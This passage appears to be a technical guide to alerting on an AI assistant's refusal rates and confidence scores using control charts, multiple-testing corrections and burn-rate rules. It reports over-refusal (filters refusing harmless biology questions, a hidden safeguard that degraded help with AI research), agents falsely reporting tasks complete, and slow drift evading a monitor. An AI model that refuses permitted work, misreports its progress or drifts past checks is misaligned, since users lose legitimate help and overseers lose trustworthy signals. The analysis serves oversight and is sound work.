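where *x*ₜ is the newest rate, μ₀ the baseline, σ₀ its standard deviation and *L* usually 3. It works well for large jumps. If the bank's refusal rate rises to 3%, practically every full interval will exceed 2.42%. But if it rises only to 2.2%, about one interval in 16 will, and the alert will take 80 minutes on average. That average is the detection delay, the time or number of responses between a change and the alert. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the Shewhart chart loses information because it ignores earlier observations. Five intervals in a row at 2.3% are strong evidence of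 a change, but the chart treats each one as unremarkable.

An EWMA chart (exponentially weighted moving average) keeps a running average that gives recent intervals more weight:

*E*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*E*ₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, the newest rate makes up a fifth of the average, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the limit can be tighter. Once the chart has been running for a while, the standard deviation of the average is σ₀√(λ ÷ (2 − λ)), which here is a third of 0.14 points. The three-sigma limit is therefore 2.14%.

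A CUSUM chart (cumulative sum) adds up the excess over the baseline:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ₀ − *k*)

The allowance *k* is usually half the rise that the operator wants to catch. It pulls the sum down towards zero while the rate is normal, and the chart raises an alert when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. To catch a rise from 2% to 2.2%, the bank could use *k* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.5 percentage points, which would give roughly one false alarm every three days, close to the Shewhart chart's rate. Here are all three charts over six intervals after such a rise:

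| Interval | Refusal rate | Shewhart (limit 2.42%) | EWMA (limit 2.14%) | CUSUM (threshold 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10% | No alert | 2.02% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.31% | No alert | 2.08% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.15% | No alert | 2.09% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 2.28% | No alert | 2.13% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.12% | No alert | 2.13% | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2.24% | No alert | 2.15%, alert | 0.60, alert |

The EWMA and CUSUM charts both raise an alert after half an hour, while the Shewhart chart has not yet raised one. Since the EWMA and CUSUM differ so little here, an operator may prefer the EWMA because it appears on the dashboard as a smoother version of the refusal curve. The CUSUM has the stronger mathematical guarantees, but it has to start again from zero after each alert. However, the international standard *Control charts* includes a "fast initial response" version that starts partway to the threshold, so it raises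 another alert sooner if the fault is still present.

### A CUSUM that updates after every response

A CUSUM doesn't have to wait for an interval to end. Xie and colleagues describe a version that updates after every observation. The operator names the usual rate, 2%, and a raised rate that it wants to catch, say 3%. Each response then adds the logarithm of its probability at the raised rate divided by its probability at the usual rate:

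- A refusal adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.02) = 0.405.
- Any other response adds ln(0.97 ÷ 0.98) = −0.0103.

As before, the sum can't go below zero. At the usual rate of two refusals per 100 responses, the sum changes by 2 × 0.405 − 98 × 0.0103, or about −0.2, so it keeps returning to zero. At three refusals per 100, it changes by 3 × 0.405 − 97 × 0.0103, or about +0.22, so it climbs.

The threshold controls how often false alarms occur. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough. It gives the standard result that a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. A threshold of ln 10,000,000 ≈ 16.1 therefore guarantees an average of at least ten million responses before a false alarm, which is about three and a half days of the bank's traffic.

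The detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per response after the change. At a 3% refusal rate, the average gain is 0.03 × 0.405 − 0.97 × 0.0103 = 0.0022, so the chart needs about 7,300 responses to detect the change. That takes under four minutes at 10,000 responses every five minutes, or about 15 minutes at 2,500 every five minutes, as in the Sunday example.

The bank's noon edit raised the rate to 4%, which is higher than this chart was designed for, so the sum climbs faster, by about 0.0064 per response. It crosses the threshold after about 2,500 responses, a little over a minute after noon, when the assistant has refused about 50 more requests than usual. The 3% rule took about four minutes longer, until the end of the first full interval, and by then there had been about 200 extra refusals. To detect the change sooner with the chart, the operator needs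 a label for each response as soon as it ends. Classifier blocks are already labeled, but a model judge working through a queue could easily take more than four minutes.

A chart designed for a rise to 3% is poor at detecting smaller rises. At 2.5%, the average gain is 0.00014 per response, about a sixteenth of the gain at 3%, and an alert depends mostly on a chance run of refusals. The operator should therefore set the raised rate to the lowest rate worth investigating.

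No other rule could detect the change much faster under the same conditions. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the delay is exactly the shortest possible. Both results assume independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change.

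The guarantee also greatly understates the average gap between false alarms for rare events such as refusals. With the threshold at 16.1, the actual average is roughly six billion responses, or about six years of traffic. A threshold of 10 would still average more than ten million responses between false alarms and would shorten the delay to about 4,500 responses. An operator can find a suitable threshold by simulating the chart on random refusals at the usual rate.

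Clustering by user can remove this safety margin. If the variance is 2.8 times larger, as in the earlier example, a chart with a threshold of 16.1 would raise several false alarms a day, because one user's burst of refusals can raise the sum sharply. Multiplying the threshold by 2.8, to 45, restores roughly the original protection against false alarms. The delay in detecting a rise to 3% then grows to about 20,000 responses, or ten minutes, which is slower than a Shewhart chart with its limit at 2.70%. How quickly a CUSUM detects a large jump therefore depends heavily on whether the responses are independent. Its advantage on small, lasting changes depends less on independence, because both kinds of chart must be adjusted for the same clustering.

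### Have these charts been tested on assistants?

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes using this kind of chart on deployed language models. Yao Xie, also an author of the 2021 survey, wrote the article in June 2026 as an invited discussion for the journal *The American Statistician*. The operator would reduce each interaction to a score, learn how the scores behave in a healthy reference period, and raise an alert when a running statistic crosses a threshold. Xie lists refusal behaviour and calibration among the things worth monitoring. Xie also warns that interactions with an assistant depend on one another, because people react to earlier answers and applications feed the model's output back to it. The statistics should therefore test whether the scores have changed given the earlier interactions.

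Xie's article contains no new theorem or experiment, and Xie has not tried the proposal on a live assistant. Xie does point out that the operator may have to recalibrate its confidence scores after an alert.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested a CUSUM at a smaller scale, looking for the point within a single answer where a language model starts making things up. The CUSUM, which used learned scores, missed some cases. In the rest, it raised the alert 11 to 13 tokens after that point, compared with 31 tokens for a simpler method with the same rate of false alarms. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 1%, roughly a tenth of the CUSUM's delay. Watching a refusal rate is a different task, in which the operator can measure the usual rate precisely, but these results are still a reason to treat the 7,300 responses calculated above as a best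 case.

### Alerts on confidence scores

A refusal either happens or doesn't, but confidence scores can change in several ways, so an operator can set an alert on the share of answers below a cut-off, the average score, or the whole distribution.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and 10% of the bank's answers usually score 0.4 while the other 90% score 0.8. The low-confidence share is then 10% and the average score is 0.76. Over 10,000 answers, the share has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so its upper limit is 10.9%. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, so the standard error of the average is 0.12 ÷ √10,000 = 0.0012 and its lower limit is about 0.756.

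To compare whole distributions, the operator can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score, it calculates the share of answers at or below that score in the baseline and in the new interval, and it reports the largest difference:

*D* = max |*F*₀(*x*) − *F*₁(*x*)|

The test signals a change if *D* exceeds *c*√((*n*₀ + *n*₁) ÷ (*n*₀*n*₁)). Dolin and colleagues give *c* = 1.36 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. That chance is normal for a single scientific test, but it would produce about 14 false alarms a day on a chart checked 288 times a day. Reducing it to 0.135%, the same as for the three-sigma limit, requires *c* = 1.91. With 10,000 answers in each group, the limit on *D* is 0.027.

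| What happens | Share below 0.5 | Average score | *D* | Which alerts go off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0.760 | 0 | None |
| 2% of all answers fall from 0.8 to 0.4 | 12% | 0.752 | 0.02 | Share and average |
| All the answers at 0.8 fall to 0.7 | 10% | 0.670 | 0.90 | Average and distribution |
| Half the answers at 0.8 fall to 0.7, half rise to 0.9 | 10% | 0.760 | 0.45 | Distribution only |

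The last row could result from a reorganisation of the bank's documents that gives the assistant better material on cards and worse material on mortgages. The improvement and the fault cancel out in the average, and neither moves an answer across the cut-off. Only the test on the whole distribution detects the change, although an operator who plotted cards and mortgages separately would see both movements in the averages. In the second row, that test missed a small fault that both simpler measures caught, because it tests for every possible kind of change at once.

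Other measures of the distance between two distributions have no ready-made limit, so Dolin and colleagues recommend a permutation test for them. The software pools the old and new scores, shuffles them into two random groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the groups. It repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one estimates the probability of seeing such a difference by chance. An operator who checks every five minutes would need many more shuffles, because 1,000 are too few to reliably estimate a probability as small as 0.135%. The software should also keep each user's answers together when it shuffles, or the clustering problem will return.

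The average score suits a CUSUM because a small fault in document retrieval may lower many scores slightly. But the response-by-response version needs the probability of every score before and after the fault, and the probabilities after a fault aren't known in advance. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) constructs a detector that doesn't require these probabilities and works for any quantity with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as a score between 0 and 1. The paper proves that the detector's delay approaches the theoretical minimum as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter.

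A distribution test is better suited to opening a ticket than to waking an engineer. It doesn't show whether answers have become better or worse, and any harmless shift in the scores will set it off, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's warning about new instructions and answer formats applies especially to it. The low-confidence share is easier to act on because an engineer can immediately read some of the answers below the cut-off.

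### Slow drift

All these rules compare the current rate with a baseline, so the result depends on how the operator updates that baseline. Suppose the bank's refusal rate climbs by 0.02 percentage points a day, perhaps because someone adds a small restriction to the system prompt every few days. After 50 days the rate has gone from 2% to 3%. The CUSUM above could detect a sudden rise of that size in under four minutes.

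If the baseline is the average of the previous seven days, its data is on average four days old. The baseline rises with the drift, so the current rate is never more than about 0.08 points above it, far below the 0.42 points needed for an alert on a five-minute interval. With a fixed baseline of 2%, the rate would reach the alert threshold of 2.42% after three weeks. Comparing daily totals with the fixed baseline would reveal the rise within two or three days, because their standard error is so small.

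Daily totals don't help if the software estimates both the baseline and the standard deviation from the same recent days, because the drift makes those days look more variable. For a steady rise, leaving out random noise, the newest value is always

√(3(*w* + 1) ÷ *w*)

standard deviations above the average of the previous *w* values. For a seven-day window this is 1.85, and for long windows it approaches 1.73. The speed of the rise doesn't appear in the formula, so once a steady rise fills the window, a three-sigma rule will not detect it, however steep it is.

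A rolling baseline also absorbs sudden jumps, but later. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that after a lasting jump, a chart with a rolling baseline has a better-than-chance probability of raising an alert only until the window has filled with data from after the jump, when the raised level becomes the baseline. They note that the same is true of a CUSUM whose reference comes from a rolling window. If nobody acted on the noon edit and the bank's matched baseline covered four weeks, the baseline would climb by half a percentage point a week. In the fourth week it would be 3.5%, with a limit of 4.05%, so a refusal rate of 4% would no longer count as a spike, and repairing the fault would look like a sudden fall.

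Helm and colleagues also simulated the problem with five AI agents based on GPT-4o mini, which exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to some questions changed over time. From step 400, one agent began giving the others a useless stock phrase, eventually in 75% of its replies. When the agent reached that rate over 10 steps, a chart with a 200-step rolling baseline clearly detected the change. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the change and it mostly raised no alarm, although the other agents' accuracy fell and remained lower. A chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised false alarms as honest agents learned new answers. Helm and colleagues conjecture but haven't proved that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and catch every slow attack. For the hundreds of repeated runs, they used a simple program in place of the language model.

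An operator can handle this by keeping two baselines. The rolling baseline follows the daily and weekly cycles and is used to catch jumps. The fixed baseline comes from a period when someone had checked that the assistant was behaving properly, and the software compares it with each day's or week's total. It should change only when a person decides to change it. If the bank launches an investment account and the refusal rate settles at 2.3% because more customers ask which shares to buy, someone can read a sample of the new refusals, confirm that the assistant is right to decline, and move the fixed baseline to 2.3%.

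## Alert rules across many groups of users

As the Portuguese example showed, a fault in a small slice barely changes the overall refusal rate, so an alert on the total can come very late. Suppose 20 of the example assistant's 10,000 responses per interval are in Icelandic, and a new version of the safety filter blocks all of them. The dashboard would show about 220 refusals instead of 200, or 2.2%, which is below the three-sigma limit of 2.42%. The alert would take about an hour and a half on average, and by then the assistant would have refused nearly 400 Icelandic requests. A separate curve for Icelandic would jump from 2% to 100% in the first interval.

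Separate curves produce more false alarms. An operator who keeps one curve for each of 500 business customers and checks each curve 288 times a day makes 144,000 checks a day. At the three-sigma rate of 0.135%, chance alone produces about 194 false alarms a day, or one every seven and a half minutes. The number is even higher when each customer receives few responses. With 20 responses per interval, three refusals are enough to cross the limit. This happens by chance in 0.71% of intervals, producing about 1,000 false alarms a day.

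### Stricter limits

The operator can keep the total at 0.39 false alarms a day, the same as for a single curve, by allowing each of the 500 curves only 1/500 of the original 0.135% false-alarm probability. This Bonferroni correction raises the limit from 3 to about 4.55 standard errors.

The new limit slows detection. In a slice with 1,000 responses per interval and 20 expected refusals, an exact calculation gives a limit of 44 refusals, compared with 34 under the three-sigma rule. If a fault doubles the slice's refusal rate to 4%, the alert goes off in about 29% of intervals instead of 85%, and the average delay grows from about six minutes to 17.

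For a CUSUM, dividing the permitted number of false alarms by 500 adds ln 500 = 6.2 to the threshold. In the earlier example, this adds about 2,800 responses to the delay of 7,300 responses. The whole service produces 2,800 responses in under two minutes, but a customer with 20 responses per interval takes almost 12 hours to reach that number.

### Limiting the share of alerts that are false

False-discovery control limits the expected share of alerts that are false instead of their number. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts by calculating a p-value for each slice. This is the probability of seeing at least that many refusals if nothing has changed. The software ranks the slices from the lowest p-value to the highest and finds the largest *k* for which

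*k*th lowest p-value ≤ *k* × *q* ÷ *m*

where *q* is the target share and *m* the number of slices. It then raises an alert for the first *k* slices. With 500 slices and a target of 10%, a slice that has changed alone needs a p-value of at most 0.0002. If 50 slices change together, the 50th needs only 0.01. The method therefore helps most when one fault affects many customers.

Even with the 10% target, a live dashboard can produce many false alerts. On a day when nothing is wrong, every alert is false, and the procedure can still raise one in up to 10% of intervals, or about 29 times a day. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite average time to its first false alarm has a worst-case false-discovery rate of 100%, because an operator might act on the first alert when nothing has changed.

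They propose dividing the error by the expected monitoring time, a measure they call "error over patience". An operator that wants a false-discovery rate of at most 10% over an average of one week, or 2,016 intervals, would set the limit at 0.10 ÷ 2,016, or about 0.00005 per interval. If nothing changes, the first false alarm in any slice then takes at least 70 days on average. In their simulations with fixed change times, their version of Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the real changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM adjusted for time.

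Other methods spread an allowance for errors over a long series of tests. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each alert restores some. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, point out that this fails when faults are rare, because after a long healthy period the allowance is almost gone and even a serious fault may not trigger an alert. Their solution gives old tests less and less weight, which keeps the alert threshold from shrinking to nothing, but the guarantee then mainly covers recent alerts.

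### Slices with little traffic

A minimum volume prevents alerts based on a handful of responses. In Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, the need for one is clear. Singh drew daily batches from a fixed set of US census records and compared each batch with the full set for 30 simulated days, so every alarm was false. One common measure, the population stability index, compares two histograms and used the same cut-off for every batch size. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. (Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms for other tests, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it.)

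If the bank requires 200 responses before it checks a slice, it checks the Icelandic slice once every 50 minutes. A fixed minimum per five-minute interval would be worse, because the Icelandic slice would never reach it.

Pooling allows earlier checks by mixing a slice's own count with its usual rate:

pooled rate = (refusals + *k* × usual rate) ÷ (responses + *k*)

The larger *k* is, the more evidence it takes to change the result. With *k* = 200 and a usual rate of 2%, two refusals in 20 responses give a pooled rate of 2.7% instead of 10%. If all 20 responses are refusals, the pooled rate is 10.9%, so an alert set at 5% goes off immediately. Moderate faults take longer to detect. If a fault raises the Icelandic refusal rate to 20%, the pooled rate typically takes three intervals to pass 5%. A new slice can use the average rate of all slices as its usual rate, but one with enough history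 should use its own. Otherwise a customer whose medical questions normally produce 8% refusals will always appear to have a fault.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared six methods on 100 simulated data streams. A method that shrank its estimates of the changes, a related form of pooling, did better as more streams changed together. When only one stream changed, methods that discounted weak signals detected the change fastest. An operator could run one method of each kind, since a broken classifier may slightly affect every language, while a bad translation may severely affect only one.

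### Waiting for more evidence

Another rule raises an alert only if a curve stays above its limit for two intervals in a row. If the intervals are independent, this cuts the 194 false alarms a day to 0.26. With 20 responses per slice, the 1,000 false alarms fall to about seven. The reduction is smaller if one persistent user causes both high counts.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* advises against long waiting periods before an alert fires because they delay the alert for a total outage as much as for a mild one. Long waits can also miss intermittent faults. A rule that requires ten minutes of continuous errors never fires for a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. The operator can reduce both problems by keeping the wait short and skipping it for very large jumps in the monitored rate.

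The operator can also require a second signal, such as a rise in the share of customers who ask for a human. If that signal rises by chance in 1% of intervals, independently of refusals, the 194 false alarms fall to about two. But if each signal detects 80% of faults independently, requiring both detects only 64%.

For services with few users, Google suggests generating artificial requests. The bank could send test questions in Icelandic every few minutes and check the answers. Failed tests should be an additional reason to raise an alert, but alerts should not require them. Google warns that successful test requests can hide a problem that affects only real users.

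### Pages and tickets

An alert should wake someone only if waiting until morning would cause substantial harm and the engineer can do something about it. For the example assistant, a reasonable starting policy would be:

| What the monitor finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Overall refusal rate above 3% in a full interval | Page at once |
| More than half of a slice's responses are refusals, with at least 15 refusals and five users | Page at once |
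| Classifier blocks fall to zero | Page at once, because the filter may be down |
| A slice with at least 1,000 responses stays above its limit for two intervals | Page at once for urgent services, otherwise a ticket |
| A daily total is above the fixed baseline, or the distribution of confidence scores has changed | Ticket |
| A small slice crosses its limit once | Record it without notifying anyone |

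The Icelandic fault would trigger the second rule after five minutes if it affected at least five users. The five-user minimum prevents one person's script from paging an engineer.

Setting separate rules for 500 customers would be too much work. Google recommends sorting request types into a few classes by importance and using the same settings for every service. The bank might put requests about stolen cards in the top class and requests about names for savings pots in the lowest.

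Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an account of how the company handles failures in its software build system, gives a sample rule that pages an engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window. For refusals, the exception for deployments would be a mistake, because a deployment often causes the fault, as the bank's noon edit did.

The alert itself should save the engineer the first few minutes of searching. Alex Palcuie, in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk on responding to incidents at Anthropic, recommends giving an AI agent the query behind the alert and having it break down the data, compare traffic with the previous week, list recent changes and trace one failed request. Much of this can go straight into the alert:

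| Field | Icelandic alert |
|---|---|
| What happened | 20 refusals in 20 responses from 12:00 to 12:05; usual number 0.4 |
| Who is affected | 14 users in three products; other languages normal |
| Type of refusal | All classifier blocks, with no category |
| Same time last week | No refusals in 22 responses |
| Recent changes | New filter version at 11:58 |
| Evidence | The query, and identifiers of three refused requests |
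| First step | Restore the previous filter version |

If a fault pushes 300 curves over their limits, the engineer should get one page listing the affected slices. Request identifiers let an engineer with permission read the requests, so the alert doesn't need to include customers' words.

### Burn-rate alerts

Many software teams already use a different kind of alert, based on how many failures they will accept. They set a service-level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the permitted one, so a service with a burn rate of 1 uses its whole budget in 30 days.

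Google recommends paging someone when the service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in an hour. Since 30 days have 720 hours, this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4, which also appears in Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*. The burn rate must also exceed 14.4 over the last five minutes. Without this second condition, the alert could continue for nearly an hour after someone had fixed the fault.

Suppose the bank treats every refusal as an error and allows 3%. Google's recommended rules would then work like this:

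| Periods that must both exceed the rate | Burn rate | Refusal rate needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour and 5 minutes | 14.4 | 43.2% | Page |
| 6 hours and 30 minutes | 6 | 18% | Page |
| 24 hours and 2 hours | 3 | 9% | Ticket |
| 3 days and 6 hours | 1 | 3% | Ticket |

The noon edit, which doubles refusals from 2% to 4%, would never trigger a page. It would open a ticket after 36 hours, when the three-day average passes 3%, and by then the assistant would have refused 86,400 more requests than usual. Google describes a more extreme case, a service with a target of 90%. Even a total outage there has a burn rate of 10, so a rule that requires a burn rate of 14.4 can never go off.

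The rules work better if the budget covers only refusals above the baseline. If the bank allows this excess to be 0.1% of responses, the first rule pages someone when refusals average 1.44 percentage points above the baseline for an hour. After the noon edit the excess is 2 points, so the hourly average reaches that threshold after 43 minutes and about 1,700 extra refusals. This is much slower than the 3% rule, which takes five minutes, but it measures accumulated harm and ignores brief jumps.

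The calculation has to include intervals below the baseline, so that they offset those above it. If the bank counted only positive differences, chance variation would use up more than half of the budget even in a healthy service. The baseline also has to be accurate, because setting it 0.1 points too low would use up the entire budget.

A budget for false refusals better reflects what users care about. A wave of forbidden requests would not use any of it, but nearly all of the extra refusals after the noon edit would count against it. However, it is hard to judge which refusals are false. If a model judge wrongly labels 5% of correct refusals as false, a healthy refusal rate of 2% produces an apparent false refusal rate of 0.1%, which is the whole budget. The bank could base fast alerts on excess refusals and have people check a sample of refusals to track a monthly budget for false ones.

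### Language models as dashboard readers

Instead of using these rules, an operator could ask a language model to watch the dashboard. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tried this in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, a study of programs that AI agents wrote to add and remove servers for a simulated online service. The researchers replayed ten-day deployments in which conditions changed at the start of the fourth day. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose language model, read hourly summaries of ten normal days and of the deployment so far, and after each day it decided whether the service had changed. When it first reported a change, an agent was called in to repair the program, and each deployment allowed only one repair session.

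In 57% of 46 deployments, GLM-5.2 reported a change before there was one. It had only three chances to make this mistake in each deployment, so if its answers were independent, each had about a one in four chance of being wrong. The false reports used up the only repair session. Over the ten days, the service kept 55% of its normal task success.

A programmed monitor did much better on the same deployments, preserving 83%. It learned the normal ranges of various statistics from 20 healthy runs and raised an alarm when a deployment left those ranges. It caught all 46 failures but also raised an alarm for about half of the changes that did little harm. An even simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a day's success fell below half of its previous level, preserved 82%. However, the checks that the agents had written into their own programs missed 64% of the failures they were tested on, and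 GLM-5.2 was not clearly better or worse than they were.

The study is weak evidence about what the best models could do. Cao and colleagues tested one model, GLM-5.2, as a daily trigger, without extended reasoning. In another part of the study, Codex, an OpenAI coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, analysed recorded runs with its own code. In an arcade game, it recognised all 120 runs in which a change had made the program fail, and it raised no false alarms on 80 unchanged runs. Codex had complete recordings and time to analyse them, while GLM-5.2 had to decide day by day.

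The simulated service also differs from an assistant in that its failures reduce the program's normal performance by at least half, while an assistant's operator may want to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 2.5%. Distinguishing that rise from chance variation requires a calculation, which a model reading a table might not do without a tool for it. Refusal counts are simpler, though, than the study's mix of measurements. An operator can easily test a model by showing it several weeks of healthy data and counting its false alarms.

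Programmed detectors have not always had an advantage on other tasks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found that neither language models nor conventional forecasting methods could reliably predict which AI training runs would fail from the runs' early records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), however, reported a large gap between methods for detecting tasks that an AI agent had wrongly reported as complete. When each method could flag 10% of the tasks, a simple trained detector found 72% of these cases, though half of its flags were wrong. The best model judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, found 13%. The methods were reading individual task records, so the result bears more on labelling responses than on reading charts.

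Palcuie finds Claude extremely fast at searching logs and measurements but unreliable at explaining them. In one recurring type of incident, the servers lose stored work and have to repeat it, so requests and errors rise together. Claude kept concluding that the company had too many requests and needed more servers, even though Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times.

Anthropic's build-system team uses fixed rules to raise alerts. Claude then investigates the alerts and helps decide whether to call an engineer. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Anthropic does not report how often that analysis is correct.

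## What a spike means and how its cause is found

When an alert reports a spike in refusals, it is tempting to conclude that the assistant has got worse. That conclusion holds only if four things are true:

1. The assistant is declining a larger share of requests, rather than the software labelling more responses as refusals.
2. It is declining requests that it would have answered before, rather than getting more requests of a kind that it always declined.
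3. The operator's policy allows those requests, so the new refusals are false refusals.
4. The change has no benefit that outweighs the false refusals, such as stopping harmful requests that used to get an answer.

The bank's refusals could double from 200 to 400 per interval for any of the reasons below, but only a faulty filter clearly meets all four conditions:

| Cause | Is it declining more? | Does it treat the same request differently? | Are the new refusals false? | Has the assistant got worse? |
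|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of harmful requests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deliberate tightening | Yes | Yes | Some | Depends on what it now stops |
| Faulty filter | Yes | Yes | Nearly all | Yes |
| Changed detector | No | No | There are none | No |

In logs from a free public chatbot, Kireyev found that one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of risky prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev attributes the rise to the content and riskiness of the prompts. Adding the date to a statistical model that already included these factors hardly improved its predictions of which prompts GPT-4 Turbo would refuse. Someone monitoring only the refusal rate could have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 Turbo had become three times as strict.

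When an assistant's rules have been deliberately tightened, more refusals may mean that the change is working. If a bank decides that its assistant should stop giving tax advice, refusals should rise. But the assistant may also start refusing to help customers download a tax certificate, which the bank still allows. Someone has to read a sample of the new refusals to see how many are correct and how many are mistakes.

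A change in what the software records can cause a spike, just as a changed detector can. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, a hidden safeguard made the model less helpful with requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed to send such requests visibly to another model (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A count of visible fallbacks would then rise even if the company intervened as often as before. Some of the rise could also reflect more interventions, since Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives. A company spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers (Fortune, 2026).

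Even when a filter refuses too much, the model behind it may be as capable as ever. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 got 79.7% right and the older Claude Opus 4.8 got 95.0%. But Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions and got 96.6% of the rest right. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the refused questions might have been harder than average. However, the other three models all answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so most of those questions were probably not hard.

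### Why a fall can be as serious as a rise

If the bank's safety filter stops working, the 600 requests an hour that it would have blocked reach the model, which may answer some of them. The refusal rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, because the filter's 50 classifier blocks per interval disappear, and on a chart this looks like an improvement.

A refusal target creates the same risk. A team told to bring refusals below 1.6% could do so by correcting false refusals or by switching off the filter.

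*BioFirewall* (2026), a study of how to screen for dangerous genetic designs, includes a comparison that illustrates the problem. It recorded how often three Claude models refused to engage with genetic sequences, some for toxins and others harmless:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

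Haiku 4.5 is the best of the three if we count only refusals of harmless sequences, but it also allowed every toxin. The only sequence it flagged was harmless and contained invalid characters.

The overall refusal rate depends little on how a model handles toxins when most sequences are harmless. If 1% of sequences were toxins, Opus 4.8 would refuse 0.01 × 76.4% + 0.99 × 6.6% = 7.3% of all sequences. If a fault then made it accept every toxin, the overall rate would fall only to 6.5%.

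The operator therefore needs to track the false refusal rate together with the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers. Live logs don't mark which requests are harmful, so the simplest way to measure this share is to send the assistant test requests that it should decline. Even if the assistant declines all *n* requests in a test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the 95% limit), or 3% for 100 requests.

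The operator also has to decide how to trade the two kinds of error against each other. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest giving each outcome a cost and adding up the costs, weighted by how often each outcome occurs:

expected loss = Σ share of responses × cost

One filter might falsely refuse 2% of all requests and let the assistant answer harmful ones in 0.1% of cases, while a looser filter has rates of 0.5% and 0.3%. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a false refusal, the strict filter is better, with an average loss per request of 0.03 against 0.035, counting each false refusal as 1. If a harmful answer is five times as bad, the looser filter is better, with 0.02 against 0.025. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from the refusal data.

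### Claude Fable 5 and biology questions

Anthropic launched Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on June 9, 2026. Classifiers checked requests for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. In Claude's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the requests they caught. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and warned that some of the caught requests would be harmless.

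Anthropic made Fable 5's biology filter very broad on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

The average could still be below 5% because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. If 3% of sessions include a biology question and nearly all of those trigger the filter, biology adds only about three percentage points to the overall rate. Outside testers whose tests included more scientific questions got much higher figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from several of them. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small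 test from the days after the launch.

| What the figure covers | Share refused or sent to another model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Artificial Analysis's mix of ten tests | About 8% | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
| MedQA exam questions | 17.4% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases from symptoms | 99.4% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
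| High-school biology | 100% (15 of 15) | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |

The figures count different things (sessions, tasks and questions), so they don't rank the tests precisely. But a company that built a biology tutor on Fable 5 would have learned almost nothing about its own service from the 5% average.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes user complaints that harmless requests set off the filter and that sessions stopped mid-task. People also joked about the filter, and one observer wrote that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

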